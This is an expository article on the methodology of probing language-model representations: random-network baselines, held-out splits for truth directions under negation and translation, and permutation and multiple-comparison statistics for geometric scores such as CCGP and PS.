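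Residual connections add each update to the token's vector instead of replacing it. In an untrained BERT, the attention update is at most about 0.31 times as long as the vector, and the feed-forward update about 0.36 times. Both updates point in random directions, so each layer multiplies the cosine between a token's vector and its original embedding by 0.90 to 0.94. After 12 layers, this cosine is roughly 0.3 to 0.5, compared with about 0.04 for unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions.

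Suppose the door and soup sentences each end with a full stop, where the researcher reads the activation. Replacing "now" with "not" changes the average that reaches the full stop by nearly the same vector in both topics, so PS for negation stays close to 1. PS would be somewhat lower at the words "open" and "hot", because the feed-forward layers transform the change differently at different words.

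Attention is less uniform in wider networks. With 4,096 dimensions and the same σ, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.6, and the weights typically differ by a factor of 5. But in the first layer, apart from the effect of position, the weight depends only on the word and on the token that receives the average. The cue word therefore gets about the same share of attention in every sentence of similar length, and the result is still a weighted sum of word vectors.

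### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that much research on neural networks is open to the same kind of error. They gave a randomly initialized BERT 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its neurons correlated with sentiment, and probes predicted sentiment better than chance.

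These two findings have different causes. If one tests each of a layer's 768 neurons at the 5% level without correction, about 38 will pass by chance, as voxels did in the salmon. Correcting for the number of tests solves this problem. The probes succeed because the network, unlike the salmon, receives information about the stimulus. The words "boring" and "wonderful" reach every layer, so a probe can predict sentiment from an untrained network even on new sentences, whatever correction is applied.

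Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing the trained network with a set of random ones. One reinitializes the network B times, trains the same probe on each copy, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 = 0.048, so the trained network has to score higher than all 20 for its score to be significant at the 5% level.

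They applied the test to three probing tasks:

- **Sentiment in BERT:** Every trained layer was far better than guessing on 1,000 sentences, but none was significantly better than the random networks.
- **Parts of speech in BERT:** Only the middle layers remained significant, and the effects were much smaller than in a comparison with a majority-class guess.
- **Coordinates of places in Pythia-160m:** Random layers on top of the trained embeddings still gave an R² of about 0.38. The last trained layers were significantly better than the random ones.

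The sentiment result shows that a comparison with guessing greatly overstates the evidence that BERT represents sentiment. It does not show that BERT lacks such a representation, since the advantage over random networks grew in the later layers and might have been significant with a larger sample.

Probes on untrained networks score near chance on some tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes on Llama-3.1-8B for the truth of statements about animal classes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. This fits the account above, because the truth of such a statement depends on which animal is paired with which class, and a sum of word vectors does not represent that pairing.

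All these tests used ordinary decoding. No published work seems to report CCGP or PS for untrained language models. The closest result may be in *Dive into the Chasm* (2024), which tested probes for parts of speech, syntactic dependencies and named entities on topics left out of training. Seven models with random weights did clearly worse than their pretrained versions on both familiar and held-out topics. Training therefore matters for this kind of transfer. But a new topic leaves most grammatical cue words unchanged, so the comparison does not show how much the untrained networks would lose if the cues changed too.

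### Which weights should be random?

A common objection is that random weights are a weak baseline. Beating them shows only that training changed something, possibly just the word embeddings. If training gives "yesterday" and "last week" similar embeddings, CCGP for tense can rise even if no later layer does anything useful. Méloux and colleagues accept that the test is easy to pass and consider the size of the improvement over the random networks more informative than passing.

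A stricter baseline keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes only the layers above them, as Méloux and colleagues did for places. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses the same construction and varies σ, which also changes how uniform attention is. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) goes further by training the embeddings and the readout on the task while the layers in between stay random. Its frozen pretrained model has the same trainable parts, so any advantage must come from the pretrained layers.

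How the random weights are drawn also matters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare several random versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. Sparse autoencoders break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model then tried to explain each feature. In many settings, features from random networks were about as easy to explain as those from trained ones.

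One baseline used Pythia's weights from before training. Others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and these resembled the trained model more closely. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. A third option is to permute the entries of each trained matrix, which preserves unusually large values as well as the mean and variance. None of the three keeps what the network learned, so a score that beats only one of them may partly reflect the scale of the weights.

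Heap and colleagues also included a control in which every occurrence of a word got a fresh random vector. Explanations of its features scored close to chance, which is good evidence that the apparent features of random networks come from word identity. Most features in the random networks also responded to only one or a few words, and they did not become more complex in later layers as they did in the trained model. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a random-weight control on Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models still scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where chance is 0.5. The paper likewise attributes these scores to the input embeddings, whose similarities survive random projections.

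Randomly rotating all of a layer's activations, one of the null models Méloux and colleagues suggest, does not work for the geometric scores. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so the null PS always equals the observed PS. The same is true of CCGP with a maximum-margin classifier, unless the pipeline rescales individual dimensions. Rotating each condition separately does change the scores, but this geometric null does not test the role of the text.

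### Scrambling the prompt or removing a cue

Scrambling the word order changes the prompt instead of the network and keeps the word counts the same. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so if the variable is which animal does the chasing, complete scrambling makes the two conditions identical and the score must fall to chance. The score can stay high for a variable marked by a single word, such as "not".

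A network that scores high on scrambled prompts may still be computing the variable. For example, suppose four sentences combine "now" or "not" with "open" or "closed", and the variable is whether the door is open. A scrambled sentence still contains both words, so a trained network might combine them correctly. A sum of word vectors has a PS of −1 for this variable, so a positive PS on the scrambled sentences would be evidence of computation that doesn't need word order.

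A drop in the score is also ambiguous, because networks rarely see garbled text in training and may process it poorly for reasons unrelated to the variable. Milder changes to the text would make a drop easier to interpret. In Zeng and Wang's game, one could shuffle whole lines within a stretch of constant context, which preserves the format and pairs such as "baf left". One could also move the responses between lines, which preserves the word counts but breaks up the pairs. If the score for context stayed high after the first change but fell after the second, the pairs would be enough to produce it, regardless of the order of the trials.

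Removing a cue is informative only if the rest of the prompt still determines the variable. Deleting "not" from "The door is not open" makes the sentence affirmative, so the score should fall sharply however well the network represents negation. In "Yesterday the dog barked", the verb still marks the past when a neutral word such as "apparently" replaces "yesterday", and the prompt stays about the same length. If CCGP for tense falls sharply after this replacement, much of the original score came from the adverb.

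### When the baseline is already perfect

Random weights can also be too strict a baseline. If the input is factorized, a sum of random word vectors has a PS of 1, and a trained layer cannot score higher. In Zeng and Wang's game, the embedding of a nonsense word is the same in both contexts, so its PS at the embedding layer would be exactly 1 (provided the words end in different tokens). The trained layers had a PS of about 0.96. Any processing that combines the word with its context is likely to distort the geometry a little, so the lower score doesn't show that the network represents the word badly.

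Garg found a clear case in which a probe scored below its baseline although the network had computed the variable. Othello-GPT is a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. A baseline that used only the colour each disc had when placed predicted the board with an accuracy of 0.80, while a linear probe for black, white and empty squares reached only 0.74. A linear probe for "mine", "theirs" and empty squares reached 0.99, compared with 0.81 for the baseline. The network had computed the changes of colour, but it represented each disc's colour relative to the player whose turn it was.

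A perfect baseline thus makes the comparison uninformative, so it is better to choose a variable on which the simple baseline fails. Truth under negation is a good candidate, because adding "not" to a true statement makes it false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tested probes trained on plain factual statements. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements, but in layers 4 to 10 they misclassified almost all negated ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both. The early layers serve as the baseline here, and since all layers receive the same text, the improvement must come from what the network computes between the early and middle layers.

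### Subtracting a baseline or removing its information

Subtracting a baseline's score from a layer's score doesn't show how much new information the layer contains. Suppose a text-only classifier gets 90 of 100 sentences right and a classifier on the layer's activations gets 95. The activation classifier might get the same 90 right plus 5 more, or it might get 86 of those 90 right plus 9 of the 10 that the text-only classifier got wrong. The difference is 5 points in both cases, but the activation classifier corrects nearly twice as many errors in the second.

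The size of the difference also depends on how much room the baseline leaves. Garg therefore divides it by the room available:

share recovered = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is the best score the full input allows. For truth tested on translations, with a ceiling of 1, the share is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.94. When the baseline is close to the ceiling, small errors in either change the share a lot, so Garg then compares the raw scores.

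Conditional probing measures new information more directly. It compares a classifier trained on the text features alone with one trained on the text features and activations together, and treats the gain as what the activations add. Garg shows that, with unlimited data, this gain is at least as large as the simple difference, and that the two are equal if the layer has kept all the relevant information in the text. Simple subtraction therefore underestimates what a layer adds when the layer has discarded some of the wording while computing something new. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) applies the same logic to test whether a model's responses in word tasks predict the similarities between its internal representations of held-out words beyond what baselines from word properties and from other models predict.

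With held-out conditions, the combined classifier can do worse than one trained on the activations alone. If a cue word appears with the past tense in the training conditions but with the present in the test conditions, the combined classifier may rely on the cue and fail, even though the activations would have been enough to decode the tense. A negative gain in CCGP is therefore not evidence that the layer lacks the variable.

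To control for word counts in PS, which has no classifier to add features to, one can predict each activation from the word counts by linear regression, subtract the prediction, and compute PS on the residuals. This removes too much if "not" occurs in all the negated prompts and nowhere else. The regression then cannot separate the vector that the word itself contributes from one that the network computed for negation, so subtracting its prediction removes both. The remaining coding directions are mostly noise, and PS is close to chance whatever the network computes.

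It is better to fit the regression on separate texts in which the word sometimes occurs without the variable and the variable without the word. For negation, these would include sentences where "not" does not negate the main claim ("not only the door but also the window is open") and sentences that negate it without "not" ("the door is hardly open"). Subtracting the fitted prediction from the experimental prompts then doesn't automatically remove everything that distinguishes the two sides. There also need to be many more of these texts than word features. Otherwise, the regression fits noise, and subtracting its predictions distorts the geometry that PS is supposed to measure.

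## Which conditions should be held out?

A CCGP of 1 shows only that a classifier generalizes across whatever differed between the training and test conditions. If a tense classifier trained on singular sentences gets every plural one right, it generalizes across number. But if "yesterday" marked the past in both sets, the score doesn't show whether the classifier would also work with "last week". The baselines above estimate how much of a score the wording could explain. Changing the wording between training and test can rule that explanation out, provided the split changes the words the classifier could have relied on.

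### From new sentences to new languages

Truth is a good example because researchers have tried many splits on it. Suppose a classifier learns to tell true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France," from false ones. The table lists possible tests, roughly from weak to strong, and every example in it is true.

| What is new in the test | Example | Cue that stops helping | Cue that can still help |
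| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences | The city of Lyon is in France. | Memorized sentences | Countries that appear mostly in true statements |
| Countries | The city of Osaka is in Japan. | Country names | Anything tied to the template |
| Template | Japan is home to Osaka. | Word positions and length | Names that often occur together |
| Cue words | The city of Osaka is not in Peru. | Names that often occur together | Features specific to geography |
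| Task | 37 + 15 = 52. | Geography | How predictable the text is |
| Language | La ville d'Osaka n'est pas au Pérou. | English words | Names, numerals and layout |

Even the weakest split can be confounded. If China is the most common country in the true statements but the countries in the false statements are drawn uniformly, a classifier can do well by calling every statement about China true. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prevented this in *The Geometry of Truth* by sampling countries for the false statements in proportion to their frequency in the true ones.

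A new template can greatly change the truth direction a classifier learns, even when the added words carry no information about whether a statement is true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions in the two templates were almost orthogonal in the early and middle layers of a Llama model. Replacing the final colon with a full stop changed little, so the final token was not responsible. Removing "Answer:" brought the directions back close to those for bare statements.

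True statements tend to pair names that often occur together, so a classifier can use this pairing as a cue, much as it can use a word like "yesterday". Marks and Tegmark measured the cue with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to each statement, which correlated with truth at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words. Negating the statements reversed the correlations, to −0.63 and −0.89, because "France" is still the most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in". A classifier might also learn to depend on the word "not", so *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses varied negations, such as "Water contains no hydrogen atoms."

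The table's order is only rough, because changing more words does not always remove more cues. "La ville de Paris est en France" replaces most of the English words but leaves "Paris" and "France" in the same sentence. Adding a single "not" is a harder test than translation for a classifier that detects matching names.

### Truth and the word "not"

Early truth classifiers failed this test. Marks and Tegmark investigated why, using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the early layers of the 13-billion model, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were perpendicular deeper in the model and aligned in later layers still. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "these two names are closely associated" and that later layers represent truth itself.

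Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), described the geometry with two directions, one for truth in general and one whose sign depends on whether the statement contains a negation. In the notation used earlier for tense and number, each centroid is

centroid = m + t·g + n·b + t·n·p

where t is +1 for true and −1 for false, n is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated, g is the general truth direction, p is the polarity-dependent one, and b is the shift due to negation alone. The coding direction for truth is then 2(g + p) in affirmative statements and 2(g − p) in negated ones. If g and p are at right angles, the cosine between the two coding directions is

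(|g|² − |p|²) / (|g|² + |p|²)

If b is also perpendicular to both g and p and there is little noise, a classifier trained on affirmative statements classifies every negated statement correctly when g is longer than p and incorrectly when p is longer. When g and p are equally long, it scores at chance on negated statements, even though truth is perfectly decodable within each kind of statement.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured how much of the truth-related variance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is explained by the general and polarity-dependent directions. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. If these shares stand in for |p|² and |g|², the cosine is about −0.6, which fits the almost complete reversal found in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, both directions explained about 0.33, so the cosine is near 0. By layer 16,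 the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so their two-dimensional picture may describe a transition inside the model rather than a fixed property.

The choice of layer complicates a result that seems to be about model size. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained classifiers on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The classifiers failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But the Llama-3.1-8B activations came from layer 12, where mixed results are to be expected. Success also meant any AUROC above 0.5, which a random direction reaches half the time. Six coin tosses give at least four heads 34% of the time, so four successes are weak evidence of generalization. Six tosses give no heads only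 1.6% of the time, so the six failures in Llama-2-7B look more like a reversal than an absence of structure.

Training after the main text-prediction phase also affects the result. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested classifiers two thirds of the way up the network using d′, the average score for true statements minus the average for false ones, in standard deviations. On negated statements, a classifier trained on simple ones had a d′ of −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in the Apertus base model. After fine-tuning on example responses, the values were +0.69 and +3.05. If the scores are normally distributed, these four values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.18, 0.16, 0.69 and 0.98. Classifiers trained on negated statements decoded their truth perfectly in the base models, so the base models did represent it. Because the reversal occurred two thirds of the way up the network, it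 is not confined to early layers.

Training on both kinds of statement largely solves the problem, because p then cancels and the average difference between true and false is 2g. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training set mainly improved accuracy on negated translations. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on lies told by a model in 52 more realistic scenarios, where ordinary logistic regression reached 79%. But because the training set now includes negated statements, the score no longer measures generalization from affirmative to negated statements. A reader asked Bürger whether the general direction might also depend on some other feature, for instance by reversing in French. Bürger replied that this could not be ruled out, since nobody can test every possible shift.

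### Scores below chance

A score well below 0.5 usually means that the coding direction is reversed in the test conditions. Swapping the classifier's two answers would turn a score of 0.1 into 0.9, so the layer does separate the two values along much the same line. Generalization has still failed, because a later layer using the same readout would get the answers wrong.

A classifier that sees only the text can get every held-out statement wrong. A large first number usually means that a statement like "Ninety-two is larger than fifty-one" is true, but that one like "Ninety-two is smaller than fifty-one" is false. Garg trained a text-only classifier on the first kind and tested it on the second, and its accuracy was 0.00. The published classifiers trained on activations scored 0.07 for LLaMA-2-13B and 0.55 for the 70B model. The 13B score could therefore arise without any representation of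 truth. The 70B score is far from the text-only score but hardly better than guessing.

Chericoni and colleagues used hippocampal recordings to classify which side of the screen the avatar was on. Their classifier scored 0.73 on the prey the patient went on to catch and 0.32 on the other prey. They attribute the lower score to an inverted axis. A classifier trained on the caught prey also scored 0.26 on the other one.

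Under the earlier assumptions, unrelated axes in these data typically have cosines of about ±0.17, which give scores of about 0.59 and 0.41. Scores of 0.73 and 0.32 would require cosines of 0.48 and −0.37. Chance alone therefore seems an unlikely explanation, although a low effective dimension would make it more plausible.

A more worrying explanation is that the training and test data come from the same recordings. Chericoni and colleagues took one set of spike trains and sorted it separately by each agent's position. Suppose the neurons encoded only the avatar's side of the screen and the classifier read it perfectly. The classifier's accuracy for a prey would then be the share of samples in which the avatar and that prey were on the same side. If that share were 73% for the chosen prey and 32% for the unchosen one, it would reproduce both scores even though the neurons encoded neither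 prey's position.

Such shares are plausible, because patients steer toward one prey while both prey flee from the avatar. Each sample also averages activity over every moment in a 40-second stretch when the prey was in one part of the screen, so a weaker tendency might be enough. The gaze scores fit the same explanation. A classifier trained on gaze scored 0.79 on the avatar, 0.62 on the chosen prey and 0.44 on the unchosen one, and patients mostly looked at the avatar or the prey they were chasing. The study's single-neuron models allow for correlated positions, but the CCGP analysis uses raw firing rates. Balancing the four combinations of avatar side and prey side would separate the two explanations.

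### What the two sides of a split can share

Prompts can have the same problem as the spike trains. The standard set of negated city statements repeats every city-country pair from the affirmative set, with "not" added and the label reversed. In Garg's analysis, a text-only classifier that had memorized some of these pairs scored 0.35 on the negated set, while a linear one that had memorized almost none scored 0.47. If a classifier recognizes a share s of the pairs and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is (1 − s)/2 when the labels reverse and (1 + s)/2 when they stay the same. A score of 0.35 corresponds to s = 0.3. With the same s, accuracy would be 0.65 on a translated or reworded test set, where the labels stay the same. Holding out the cities as well as the wording removes this effect in both cases.

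A nuisance variable can also stay correlated with the target in a balanced set. Marks and Tegmark built compound statements such as "It is the case both that ... and that ...". They made each half true with probability 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, independently of the other, so that half of the compounds are true. A classifier that ignores the second half still scores 79%, because it is right whenever the whole compound is true (50% of cases) and whenever the first half is false (29%). A score on compounds is evidence about "and" only if it is clearly higher than 79%, or if the test contains enough compounds whose first half is true and second half is false.

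Preprocessing can pass information about the test conditions to the classifier. In the parallelogram from the first section, the plural shifts every centroid by (1.5, 1) and CCGP for tense is 0.5. Subtracting the singular mean from the singular sentences and the plural mean from the plural ones moves both pairs of centroids to (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and CCGP rises to 1. The centred score measures whether the directions agree once the right threshold has been supplied, which is a legitimate but easier test. Chericoni and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling the prey data with the mean and standard deviation of the avatar's training data.

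Reporting AUROC has the same effect as choosing a new threshold for the test set. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. In the parallelogram, AUROC for the held-out plural sentences is 1, while accuracy is 0.5. Much of the work on truth directions reports AUROC, so its figures are not directly comparable with CCGP.

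Choosing the layer can also leak information. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* picked the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread, using a set of statements that included the negated ones. That choice favours layers where truth has the same direction in affirmative and negated statements, which the transfer test was supposed to check.

### Why transfer can work in one direction only

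Training on one set of statements, A, and testing on another, B, can give a very different score from the reverse. For example, truth might shift the activation by ±g in both sets, while a surface cue shifts it by ±c, where c is perpendicular to g and three times as long. The cue always goes with the true statements in set A, but occurs equally often with true and false statements in set B.

A classifier trained on A learns the direction g + c. On B, truth contributes ±1 to its output and the cue contributes ±9 (in units of |g|²), so the cue determines every answer and accuracy is 50%. A classifier trained on B learns g alone and classifies every example in A correctly. The average accuracy is 75%, but the separate scores are more useful because they show which training set contains the cue.

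Unequal difficulty can produce the same pattern without any cue, as in the trapezoid from the first section. A classifier trained on a difficult set can learn roughly the right direction and then do very well on an easy one (nearly 100% in the trapezoid). A classifier trained on the easy set does worse on the difficult one (about 60%) because even the best classifier cannot fully separate classes that overlap.

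At layer 25 of the Llama model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a classifier trained on sums with a single operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, their negations and compounds of two such statements. Classifiers trained on simple city statements did much worse on statements that require counting, such as how many of five cities are in Germany. A classifier trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on counting over five, close to the chance level of 0.5. A classifier trained on the five-city statements themselves reached only 0.82. The transferred classifier therefore recovered (0.57 − 0.5)/(0.82 − 0.5) = 22% of the above-chance AUROC that a linear readout achieved on those activations. This transfer is poor, but the low ceiling accounts for part of the shortfall.

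Averaging over splits is most misleading when some scores are reversed. In Garg's comparison, the LLaMA-2-13B classifiers scored 0.75 when trained on affirmative city statements and tested on negated ones, but 0.07 when trained on "larger" statements and tested on "smaller" ones. A reader who saw only the average, 0.41, could infer two mild failures rather than one success and one reversal. Similarly, Chericoni and colleagues' scores of 0.73 and 0.32 have an average of 0.53. A study should report each split separately, or at least the lowest score along with the mean.

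### Does truth transfer across tasks?

Paper titles in this literature range from "universal" to "orthogonal". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compares classifiers for different tasks in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Most pairs of classifier directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the classifiers transferred only within groups of similar tasks.

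But a cosine just below 0.5 is not close to orthogonal. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016. If the noise is equal in all directions, a classifier that gets 98% right on its own task would get about 85% right on another task at a cosine of 0.5, compared with 58% at a cosine of 0.1. The failed transfers are therefore better evidence for separate truth directions than the count of small cosines.

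The cosine between two classifiers' directions can also be close to zero when one classifier reverses the other's ranking. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), classifiers trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a set for detecting made-up answers. Classifiers trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The cosine between the two directions had a magnitude of only 0.08, which would give an AUROC of 0.43 at worst if noise were equal in all directions. Unequal noise could explain the lower scores, because if the activations vary little along the TruthfulQA direction, even a small reversed component separates the classes clearly. The score on held-out conditions is therefore more informative than the angle between two classifiers.

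Training on several tasks at once usually improves transfer. In *The Confidence Manifold*, it raised transfer by 42 and 33 percentage points on two question sets for Mistral-7B, but by at most about 5 points for GPT-2 models. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained on more than 40 data sets and found that their diversity mattered more than the number of examples. We would expect this if each task adds its own component to a shared direction, as negation does with p, because the task-specific components would partly cancel in a mixture and leave the shared one.

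The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. The evidence for a shared direction is good for simple factual statements in the middle and later layers of recent instruction-tuned models. It is much weaker when the model has to count or chain several operations, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that the type of truth (for example empirical, logical or fictional) also limits how far a direction generalizes. Training a classifier on one task cannot separate the shared component from the task-specific one, so the classifier's failure on other tasks does not show that no shared component exists.

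### Changing the language

Translation replaces nearly every word, but how strong a split it makes depends on what stays the same. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave models a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. They translated the rule and the examples into Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala but kept the numerals and the two answer words unchanged.

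They then looked for a small set of directions whose values, when copied from another prompt, switch the model's answer. In Gemma-3-4B, directions fitted on English prompts switched "dog" and "cat" about 98% of the time in the other languages. With "fox" and "owl" as the answers, they almost never worked, even in English. The directions were specific to the words "dog" and "cat", which the translated prompts had kept. Testing only new languages would have led to the wrong conclusion that the model has a general mechanism for choosing between two answers.

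Their evidence on the condition itself, whether the number is greater than 5, is stronger because they varied it independently of the answer word. In some prompts they swapped the rule, so that the answer for large numbers was "cat". In the middle layers, copying an activation from a prompt where the condition had a different truth value almost always changed the answer, while copying one from a prompt with the swapped rule but the same truth value almost never did. This held in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language. The shared numerals still limit the result, since "7" is the same token in every language. Writing the numbers as words would test whether the result holds without shared numerals.

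For truth, the equivalent problem is that translation leaves names unchanged. Training on affirmative English statements and testing on negated French ones would remove both the English words and the association between the names as cues, particularly if the French statements are about different cities.

A low score across languages is harder to interpret, because a model may know a fact in one language but not in another. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained small networks on invented facts about people, written in two artificial languages that shared only names, cities and years. The networks recalled more than 99% of the facts in the language they learned them in, but between 40% and 100% in the other. Transfer was worst when the language helped predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. In those cases, the networks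 represented the same fact separately in each language. One network transferred birth and death years perfectly but not cities, a difference that an average over the types of fact would have hidden.

The same correlation can spoil an experiment on a trained model if the French prompts are mostly about French cities and the English prompts about British ones. Using the same mix of countries in both languages avoids this. Training and testing a separate classifier within each language also helps. If a classifier trained on French statements can't decode truth from them, an English classifier's failure on those statements doesn't show whether the model's truth direction is shared.

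## How should scores be tested across many variables, layers and models?

The p-value of a CCGP or PS depends on how many independent observations the score is based on and how many other scores the researcher looked at. Both numbers are easy to get wrong with a language model, because a researcher can collect thousands of activations from dozens of layers with little effort.

### What counts as an independent observation?

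The number of prompts is rarely the right sample size, because prompts from one template share most of their words. Suppose each template supplies m of the n prompts, and the results for two prompts from the same template have correlation r. The average over all prompts is then only as precise as an average over

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent prompts. For 1,000 prompts from 10 templates, that is 92 if r is 0.1 and 20 if r is 0.5. More prompts from the same templates can never raise it above 10/r.

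Repeated measurements cause the same problem. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a p-value of 0.0056 for 106 observations of a feed of posts, assuming that the observations are independent, but successive observations can contain the same posts. Successive trials in Zeng and Wang's reversal game also share nearly all of their text, so Zeng and Wang average each session into one score and treat sessions as the units of analysis.

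The right unit also depends on the claim. New words and templates are enough to support a claim about one model, but a claim about language models in general needs many models, and models from the same family resemble each other. This matters when a study pools sessions from several models, as Zeng and Wang do. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) correlated measures of internal similarity with the transfer scores of 21 models. One measure had a correlation of 0.84, with a p-value of 0.0001 when the scores were shuffled freely among models. The p-value rose to 0.405 when the scores were shuffled only within families, so the measure may only distinguish one family from another. A different measure passed both tests, with p-values of 0.0001 and 0.014.

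*Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) gives general rules for shuffling grouped data. If every template has a past and a present version, one can shuffle the tense labels within each template. If each template has only one tense, all prompts from a template have to change labels together, so five past and five present templates allow only 252 labelings, however many prompts there are.

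### The smallest possible p-value

For the two geometric scores, the strictest version of this rule is to move whole conditions. Swapping the two sides of a dichotomy changes neither score, so the number of distinct dichotomies limits how small the p-value can be.

| Conditions | Distinct dichotomies | Smallest p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 126 | 0.0079 |
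| 12 | 462 | 0.0022 |
| 16 | 6,435 | 0.00016 |

A 2×2 design can therefore never give a significant result under this test. A geometric null avoids this limit by drawing new positions, but its p-values depend on the assumed distribution of those positions. Even a perfect CCGP isn't significant under this null with four conditions, because random points on a sphere reach it with matched splits one time in six.

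Independent designs help more. If a researcher built a second 2×2 design for tense with new time words, nouns and templates, random points would score perfectly in both with probability 1/36 = 0.028. With four such designs, the probability would fall to 0.0008. But if all four used "yesterday", the same word vector would appear in each, so the probabilities could not be multiplied.

### Searching 35 dichotomies in 32 layers

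Testing all 35 dichotomies of eight conditions in each of 32 layers makes 1,120 tests. At the 5% level, about 56 will be significant if every null hypothesis is true. These false positives will tend to occur in neighbouring layers, because each layer adds an update to the activations of the layer before. A chance arrangement in layer 12 will probably still be there in layer 13, so significance in several neighbouring layers is not independent replication.

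The maximum-statistic method corrects for the search while allowing for this dependence:

1. Fix the score, the dichotomies and the layers in advance, and compute all 1,120 observed scores.
2. Generate a null data set, using the same random choices in every layer, and compute its 1,120 scores. Repeat this w times.
3. For each combination of dichotomy and layer, subtract the mean of its null scores and divide by their standard deviation. Do this for the observed scores and for every null data set.
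4. Record the largest standardized score in each null data set.
5. For each observed score, count the null data sets whose largest score is at least as high. If there are b of them, the corrected p-value is (b + 1)/(w + 1).

The method controls the chance of at least one false positive, because a false positive occurs only if the largest null score exceeds the threshold. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* applies this method to brain scans and shuffles complete images to preserve the dependence between locations. Step 2 preserves the dependence between layers in the same way. Step 3 standardizes the scores because the chance range of PS can be many times wider in a layer with a low effective dimension, and that layer would otherwise set the threshold for all the others.

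It is simple to use the same random choices in every layer for a shuffle, but less obvious how to do so for a covariance-matched null. One solution is to take the activations of n reference sentences in each layer, subtract their mean, multiply each sentence's result by an independent standard normal weight, and divide the sum by √n. The resulting vector has the covariance of the reference activations. Eight sets of weights give eight null centroids, and using the same weights in every layer preserves the correlations between layers.

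The Bonferroni correction is simpler but stricter. It divides 5% by 1,120, which for normally distributed scores puts the threshold at 3.92 standard deviations. If all 32 layers gave identical results, there would be only 35 distinct tests, and a threshold of 2.98 would be enough. The maximum statistic finds the appropriate threshold from the data.

CCGP may be unable to reach either threshold. For eight random points with little noise, its standard deviation is about 0.19, so even a perfect score is only 2.6 standard deviations above chance. With four conditions and all splits, the chance that at least one of the three dichotomies scores perfectly is 3/15, compared with 1/15 for a dichotomy chosen in advance. Naming the variables of interest beforehand therefore helps, and it also reduces the number of tests. Three named variables in 32 layers require 96 tests instead of 1,120.

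The number of null data sets also limits how small a p-value can be. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. Reaching 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for 1,120 tests takes at least 22,399 null data sets. The maximum statistic can reach 0.05 with 19, though more make the result less variable. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula (b + 1)/(w + 1) gives an exact p-value under certain conditions. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages omit the added 1 and can return a p-value of zero, which stays zero under any correction.

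### Controlling the false discovery rate

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false positives but limits their expected share among the significant results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05·k/m, and counts the first k results as significant.

Suppose tense, number and negation are clearly abstract in all 32 layers, which gives 96 true discoveries. The threshold for the remaining tests is about 0.0045, a hundred times more lenient than Bonferroni, and on average four or five of those tests will pass by chance. That many false positives is acceptable in a map of where the three variables are abstract. But they could all belong to one meaningless dichotomy in neighbouring layers, and a researcher who singled out that dichotomy as a discovery would be wrong. The maximum statistic is better for claims about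 a single variable or layer.

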